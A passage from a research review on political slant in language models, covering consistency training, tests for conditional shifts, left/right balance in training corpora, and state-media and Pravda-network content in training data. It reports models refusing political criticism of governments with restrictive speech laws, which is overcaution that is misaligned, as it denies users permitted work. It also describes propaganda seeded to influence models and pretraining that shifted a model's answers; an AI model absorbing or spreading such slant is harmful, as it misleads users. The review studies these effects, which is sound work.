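The training used reinforcement learning, with about 500 prompts for each measure. For the helpfulness prompts, a judge rewarded substantive answers and penalised refusals and heavy hedging. For the sentiment prompts, the model only had to describe a controversial topic. Another model had written two reference texts for each topic, one with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. The judge placed each answer on a five-point scale between the two texts, and the reward was highest for answers in the middle.

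The researchers multiplied this framing reward by a helpfulness reward. Under their published values, a balanced and substantive answer earns 12 points, a slightly slanted but substantive one earns 6, and a balanced but evasive one earns 4. The model therefore loses fewer points for mild slant than for evasion, which is a sensible way to discourage empty answers.

| Measure | Qwen3-14B before | Qwen3-14B after |
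|---|---|---|
| Sentiment consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Even-handedness, on a separate public test | 82% | 98% |
| Position on a left–right policy scale | −8.1 | −5.0 |

On the first two measures, the trained model beat every leading model in the comparison. Its sentiment scores were lower with three other judge models, between 45.2% and 59.8%, but it still ranked first on the two measures combined. On the policy scale, simulated versions of Joe Biden and Donald Trump score −9.4 and +9.7. The trained model moved towards the centre of this scale but remained clearly on the left, so a model can evidently treat both sides much more consistently and still lean towards one side's policies.

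Telling a model to be even-handed didn't achieve the same result. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the public even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website, its sentiment consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

This method suits someone who wants an even-handed adviser. It's less suitable for someone who wants to keep the starting model's opinions, because it moves them towards a middle position the developer has defined. The researchers started with an ordinary model rather than one just trained on one-sided data, so their results don't show what share of the attitude shift from such data the method would remove.

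The researchers acknowledge that the definition of the middle is the weak point. If the reference texts are asymmetric, the trained model will learn to treat a slanted position as balanced. For example, if the left-wing text is at −8 on a scale from −10 to +10 and the right-wing text is at only +4, the midpoint is −2, so the training would reward a mild left-wing slant over true neutrality.

The researchers audited the reference texts by checking whether the model that wrote them had refused or slanted a text the wrong way, and whether a judge could tell the two texts apart. GPT-5.5 produced usable pairs for only 44.6% of topics, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which they chose, did so for 97.6%. But the audit doesn't measure whether the two texts are equally far from the centre. The texts at −8 and +4 could pass it easily, because they are far apart and slanted in the right directions. The researchers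 suggest using texts written and labelled by people in future work, which would help if the labellers came from both sides.

Political Consistency Training could also leave a conditional shift. Sentiment consistency improved on all five wordings of the requests, but each test was a single message with no information about the user. The researchers point out that users may reveal their politics gradually over a conversation.

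### A test for conditional shifts

A suitable test would compare four models: the starting model, one trained on one-sided data, one trained on the same data plus counter-content, and one trained on the same data plus an equal amount of neutral filler. Each should answer the same questions under systematically varied conditions:

- Source style. The prompt imitates the supporters' sources, the opponents' sources or a source that appears in neither, without stating an opinion. A simple classifier trained to tell the two sides' texts apart would show which words and habits are most likely to act as cues.
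- Persona. The user mentions being a van driver, a night-shift nurse or a cycling campaigner, or gives no details. These cues should appear in the user's message as well as in the standing instructions to the model, because the instructions alone were largely ineffective at shifting ideology in *Political Plasticity*.
- Language. The questions appear in the language of the training text and in others, since models can portray the same government differently depending on the language.
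- Topic. The questions cover the driving charge, related policies such as parking, and unrelated subjects such as policing.

Some prompts should also avoid looking like a test. Debevc and colleagues found that reminding a model that it was completing a political test moved most runs slightly towards the centre, which could hide a shift. The tests should include practical tasks too. Dubiński and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misaligned behaviour in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the model carried out tasks on its own.

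Researchers need to test the starting model in every condition, because models respond to political cues even without special training. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) replaced only the contested terms in a question, which reversed the model's stance in 16.9% of matched pairs for models with openly available parameters and 4.2% for closed ones. Without the starting model's results, a researcher would attribute this existing sensitivity to the training.

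The following invented results show why each condition belongs beside the average. The scores are the percentage of answers that support the charge.

| Style of the prompt | Starting model | One-sided training | Balanced training | Residual shift | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side's | 60 | 90 | 60 | 0 | 100% |
| Supporters' | 65 | 95 | 85 | +20 | 33% |
| Opponents' | 55 | 85 | 35 | −20 | 167% |
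| Average | 60 | 90 | 60 | 0 | 100% |

Balanced training reduced the average shift to zero. But the gap between the model's responses to users who write like supporters and those who write like opponents grew from 10 points to 50, so the training made the model much more likely to agree with whichever side the user sounds like.

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) already reports results separately by the user's politics. The study trained Qwen3-8B on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by the AI model Grok, and measured how often the model adopted a position. The gap in this rate between left-wing and right-wing users was 13.1 points after training on Wikipedia and −1.2 points after training on Grokipedia. An average over all users would not show either gap.

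To confirm that a cue causes a conditional shift, a researcher could train two models on the same essays. For one model, the newspaper's name would always match the side the essay takes, and for the other, the names would be random. Only the first model should change its opinion when a prompt mentions a newspaper. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) similarly compares training with and without style labels, using answers in four editorial styles from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. The economics answers from Graham and colleagues would be good material because the right-leaning and left-leaning sets answer the same 200 questions in the same dry prose, so any cue would be one the researcher had added.

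The test needs many answers to detect small shifts. With 400 independent answers per condition from each model, the margin of error on a shift is about seven points. That is enough to detect the 20-point shifts in the table, but not a shift of three or four points. Testing 40 conditions at the usual 5% threshold would produce about two false alarms on average, so any condition that shows a shift should show it again in a newly trained model.

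## Evidence from real training corpora and deployed models

Researchers built most of the training sets described so far for their experiments, and these sets were usually tiny compared with a commercial model's. Observational studies examine the corpora that developers used and the answers of deployed models, so the scale and mix of sources are realistic. But researchers don't control the balance of views in these corpora. A corpus with more left-leaning text may also have more academic or recent text, and the model trained on it may have had different post-training. If that model leans left, researchers can't tell which of these differences is responsible.

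### Counting left and right in open corpora

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled English documents from six datasets used to train three families of open models (Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia). They chose families whose training data hardly overlap, and left out code and mathematics subsets.

Two language models labelled each document left, right or neutral. They were instructed to consider partisan vocabulary (such as "death tax" for "estate tax"), the positions a text supports, and what it emphasises or omits. If one model chose a side and the other chose neutral, the document got that side's label. If they chose opposite sides, one designated model's label was used.

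| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left for each right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3 post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Better and worse answers | Olmo 3 post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

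All other documents counted as neutral, including recipes, Python exercises and texts that give both sides of a political question. The ratios therefore measure balance only across documents, not within them.

The ratios are uncertain because the two models mislabel some documents. On news articles that people had labelled, the models identified 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, which suggests that the true ratios are higher. Mistakes on neutral documents could matter more. About 94% of the Dolma 3 sample is neutral, so if the models mislabelled only 2% of neutral documents as political, those mistakes would make up nearly a third of the "political" total, and nobody knows whether they would lean left or right.

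Ceron and colleagues also checked the skew by matching documents' web addresses to a list of 94 American news outlets. Between 80% and 86% of the matched documents came from left-leaning outlets. However, 74 of the 94 outlets lean left, so a corpus that drew equally on all of them would get 79% of its documents from left-leaning outlets.

### Why a correlation of 0.88 says little about balancing

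The researchers next compared the corpora with the models on eight policy issues. GPT-5.4 mini labelled documents as supporting or opposing each policy, which gives a stance between −1 and +1:

stance = (supporting − opposing) ÷ (supporting + opposing)

Each model responded to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, answering 72 versions of each statement 30 times. Its average agreement with a statement gives its stance, on the same scale used for the training data. The correlation between a model's stances and those of its training data averaged 0.88, ranging from 0.66 for Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, to 0.96 for Olmo 3 after fine-tuning.

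The counts for RefinedWeb help to show what this correlation measures.

| Policy | Supporting | Opposing | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 839 | 217 | +0.59 |
| Liberal society | 2,044 | 641 | +0.52 |
| Larger welfare state | 658 | 310 | +0.36 |
| Open foreign policy | 475 | 307 | +0.21 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 234 | 280 | −0.09 |
| Law and order | 705 | 919 | −0.13 |
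| Restrictive financial policy | 287 | 689 | −0.41 |
| Liberal economic policy | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 |

The first four policies are left-wing and the last four right-wing, so the documents lean left on every issue. A hypothetical model that ignored these proportions and took the left-wing side of all eight issues with equal strength would have a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb, slightly higher than Falcon2's 0.88. We would therefore expect a high correlation whenever a corpus and a model both lean left, whether or not the model follows the proportions in the corpus. If the hypothetical model's lean came from post-training, equalising RefinedWeb would not change it.

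The corpora are also too similar for their effects to be separated. The stances in RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997, so Falcon2's stances must correlate with the Pile's at between about 0.84 and 0.91, even though the Pile is Pythia's training corpus, not Falcon2's.

The results for law and order do favour frequency matching, since the documents split fairly evenly on that issue and most of the models had their weakest stance on it. But RefinedWeb splits even more evenly on migration, and every model except Pythia leaned against restrictions. Ceron and colleagues describe the correlation as an association, and say it doesn't establish that altering the data would change a model's behaviour in proportion.

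They also decline to recommend equal balance. They argue that giving every opinion equal room could mean including defences of Nazism, and that real neutrality can't be achieved anyway. They would rather have developers document what is in the data, so that others can trace a model's behaviour to it. Their argument is a good objection to balancing the whole political spectrum, but a weak one for a question like the city's driving charge, where both sides are respectable.

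In practice, equalising the totals of left-leaning and right-leaning documents would leave some topics unbalanced. The two groups share many topics, but left-leaning documents cover renewable energy and minority rights more, while right-leaning documents give more space to taxes, guns and Christianity. A developer who added right-leaning documents until the totals matched would add a lot of text about guns but relatively little to counter the left-leaning text on renewable energy.

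### State media in training data

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, reports six studies that combine observation with an experiment. The first five deal mainly with China, where the government's text is easy to trace because it scripts some news articles for many outlets to carry.

The first study searched CulturaX, an open multilingual dataset built from web crawls, for text resembling Chinese state media. The researchers compared five-word sequences in 189.5 million Chinese-language documents with scripted news and articles from an official Communist Party study app. According to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, on the paper's companion site, 3.1 million documents (1.64%) were similar enough to count as matches. Among documents that mentioned the party's plenums, 24%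 matched. Many matches are probably copies. Brandon Stewart, the paper's corresponding author, describes in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) how official phrasing passes through newspapers, apps and reposts until it looks like ordinary web text. The search measured the amount of text for one side only. The documents that didn't match may be critical, neutral, or favourable but worded differently, so the study doesn't establish how unbalanced the Chinese text is.

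The second study tested whether the training data of commercial models included such text. Given the first half of a distinctive state-media phrase, the models completed it 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from general web text. *Memorization Evidence* reports higher rates for newer models. Memorised phrases are evidence that a model was trained on this text, but they don't show that its answers favour the views in it.

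In the third study, the experiment, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama-2-13b separately on three kinds of Chinese text: scripted state news, other state media, and general web text from CulturaX. A judge model compared each trained model's answers about China's leaders and institutions with those of a baseline without the added pretraining. After training on 6,400 scripted documents, the model gave the more favourable answer in about 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, with scripted news having the largest effect and general web text the smallest, as the companion page *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* shows.

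In an example from Osmonbekov (2026), *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, the baseline model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. After training on 64,000 scripted documents, the model described China as democratic and mentioned the party's concept of "people's democracy".

None of the three corpora consisted of criticism of the government, and no model was trained on a mix of such criticism and scripted news. General web text was the closest to neutral filler, but it evidently wasn't neutral. It may repeat state phrasing, or contain little criticism because so many of its writers work under censorship. It is also possible that Llama 2 knew little Chinese and the judge preferred its answers once they became more fluent. Whatever the reason, a developer who diluted scripted news with this text would be adding material that leans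 the same way.

The 80% also can't be turned into a share removed, because it counts how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much.

### The same question in two languages

The fourth and fifth studies put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. In a blinded test of GPT-3.5 by Waight and colleagues, nine people compared the answers and rated the Chinese one as more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, their ratings didn't differ meaningfully from chance, so the Chinese answers weren't simply more positive about everything. When a model judged the answers instead, the figure was 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus, all in versions that are now old. The pattern was the same for real user questions.

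The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, the researchers chose countries that were home to at least 70% of their language's speakers, so that each government could plausibly influence much of the text in that language. The models answered about 135 questions per country in English and in the local language. The less free a country's press, the more often the models' answers were more favourable to its government in the local language than in English. In countries with a free press, there was little difference between the two languages.

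Waight and colleagues later repeated this audit on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the correlation between press freedom and favourable local answers was −0.89. The replication excludes questions that a model refused to answer in either language, whereas the original study judged refusals like any other answer. *Cross-National Audit* reports refusal rates of 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 2.5% for GPT-5.5, so excluding these questions removes a lot of data for some models. Countries with less press freedom also differ in other ways, such as how much text about them exists in their own language.

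The models were presumably also trained on a great deal of English criticism of the same governments. If a model pooled all its training data about China, its answers should be equally favourable in both languages. The gaps between the languages therefore suggest that opposing content in one language need not cancel a slant in another. This is an inference, since Waight and colleagues didn't vary the amount of English criticism.

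A little algebra shows how it could happen. Suppose each text moves the model by one unit in its own language and by t units in the other, where t lies between 0 and 1. After training on 1,000 favourable texts in Chinese and 1,000 unfavourable ones in English, the shifts are:

- in Chinese: 1,000 − 1,000t
- in English: 1,000t − 1,000

With t = 0.5, the model has moved 500 units towards the government in Chinese and 500 away from it in English. Its average shift is zero, but it has a conditional shift with language as the cue. Only t = 1 makes the shift zero in both languages.

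Between Western languages, t may be close to 1. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) describes training two small models towards left-wing or right-wing views. The models' opinions shifted in all five languages studied, with no significant differences between languages on most issues. The spillover in the Llama 2 experiment was largest between languages with similar writing systems, such as Japanese and traditional Chinese. English counter-content might therefore work quite well against a slant in French but poorly against one in Chinese.

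### Other explanations for the gap

Post-training is another possible cause. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven open models before and after post-training by having them choose between countries in pairs of matched scenarios. They conclude that geopolitical bias arises in post-training. In six of the seven, post-training moved the model's preferences towards the developer's own country or region, and the French model Mistral favoured France only when the prompt was in French. The Mistral result shows that post-training can produce a preference that appears in only one language, though a home bias can't explain why American models are more favourable to China's government in Chinese. A lean from pretraining could also be present but hard to detect, because Ceron and colleagues found that pretrained models answer questionnaires erratically.

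A model may also have learned to be cautious about certain governments. Osmonbekov describes tests by Meta's Oversight Board in which ten commercial models refused 34% of requests for political criticism about countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14% for freer countries. The testers worked from Australia, where those laws don't apply. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch in its reasoning for nearly all of its refusals about Thailand and Cambodia. Such caution would make answers look favourable to a government even if what the model would otherwise write about it hadn't changed. Questions in Chinese might well trigger more of this caution, but the Board's tests didn't compare languages.

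The size of the language effect also depends on the test. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) reports that translating prompts about disputes between countries from English into Russian, French and Chinese made only a marginal difference. Debevc and colleagues found that changing the language often moved a political compass score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, but languages with little text on the web didn't move it consistently more than French or German did. Some of any gap between two languages is therefore ordinary variation, so the control questions about subjects other than China are important.

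The experiment on Llama 2 makes the training-data explanation plausible, and the cross-national pattern fits it. Neither shows how much of the gap in a commercial model comes from pretraining, because the developers don't publish their training data.

### Propaganda in an archive and propaganda in a model

The Pravda network is a group of websites that publishes huge numbers of pro-Kremlin articles, probably to influence language models. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, searched for these articles in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training text. *Pravda in the pipeline*, which DFRLab published in April 2026, reports 37 English-language Pravda pages there in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. A monthly crawl holds roughly two billion pages, so the 40,000 pages are at most 0.002% of one crawl, though the proportion could be far higher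 among pages on a subject such as Ukraine.

An archived page has several more steps to pass before it can affect an attitude. The developer has to keep it after filtering, the model has to learn something from it, and what the model learns has to change its answers. DFRLab tested the middle of this chain by giving Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening of an article and checking whether it could continue it. The results varied:

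- The model reproduced almost word for word an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about American "biolabs" in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times in 2023.
- It reproduced nothing from a website of another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, despite nearly 10,000 archived pages.
- It reproduced no articles from Glassbridge, a Chinese operation whose pages load their text with JavaScript. Common Crawl doesn't run JavaScript and had archived empty shells.
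- DFRLab couldn't test Pravda, because most of its articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

The report shows only that Pravda content is in the archive. The RT article did get into a model, but DFRLab didn't measure whether the model's opinions about Ukraine had changed. The failure to get Doppelgänger text recited doesn't prove that the model never learned from it, since a model can pick up the general meaning of text it can't recite.

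DFRLab nevertheless writes that the Pravda articles will "almost certainly" skew future answers, which goes beyond this evidence. It also writes that only full retraining can remove such material from a model. That seems too pessimistic, because in Tian and Rizoiu's experiment on capital cities, later training on true statements restored nearly all the direct answers, though other traces remained.

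Evidence from deployed chatbots doesn't settle whether balanced training data cancels these shifts. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false narratives in about a third of their responses. Chatbots that search the web can pick up a false claim while answering, even if it wasn't in their training data. An auditor would have to switch off search to tell whether a claim came from the web or from training. For their own multilingual model, TildeOpen's developers removed one-sided text rather than adding text to counter it. They excluded websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and filtered other Russian-language text by topic.

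### What a natural experiment on balance would need

Developers won't train a large model twice to settle an academic question, so researchers could look for an accident that changed the balance of a corpus. Glassbridge's web design is close to one, because a programming choice unrelated to the content kept its articles out of the archive, while press releases on the same network's sites got in.

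Ceron and colleagues counted 2.8 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the pretraining data of Olmo 2, compared with 1.77 for Olmo 3, yet they describe the political stances of the two generations as very similar. This similarity is weak evidence that balance has little effect, because the Olmo 2 model had 13 billion parameters and the Olmo 3 model 7 billion, much else about the training had changed, and both corpora still leaned left.

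A better case would need a change that affected some questions and left others alone. Suppose a newspaper group that opposes the city's driving charge had blocked web crawlers for years and then let them in, which raised the opposing share of texts about the charge from 30% to 50%. With invented figures for the models trained before and after:

| Subject | Support before | Support after | Change |
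|---|---|---|---|
| Driving charge, which the newspapers cover | 70% | 54% | −16 |
| School meals, which they don't | 62% | 57% | −5 |

The five-point fall on school meals estimates how far the new model would have moved without the newspapers. Subtracting it leaves 11 points attributable to the newspapers. This estimate is valid only if the rest of the training affected both subjects equally, so the researchers would need a dozen or more subjects of each kind rather than one.

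Researchers would also need access to the corpus, to count the supporting, opposing, two-sided and neutral texts on each subject in each language. They would need the model from before post-training, because two versions of a commercial assistant usually differ in their post-training too. The newspapers' articles would also have to be new to the corpus. If other websites had already been reprinting them, allowing the crawler to access the newspapers' sites would add copies of arguments that were already in the corpus.
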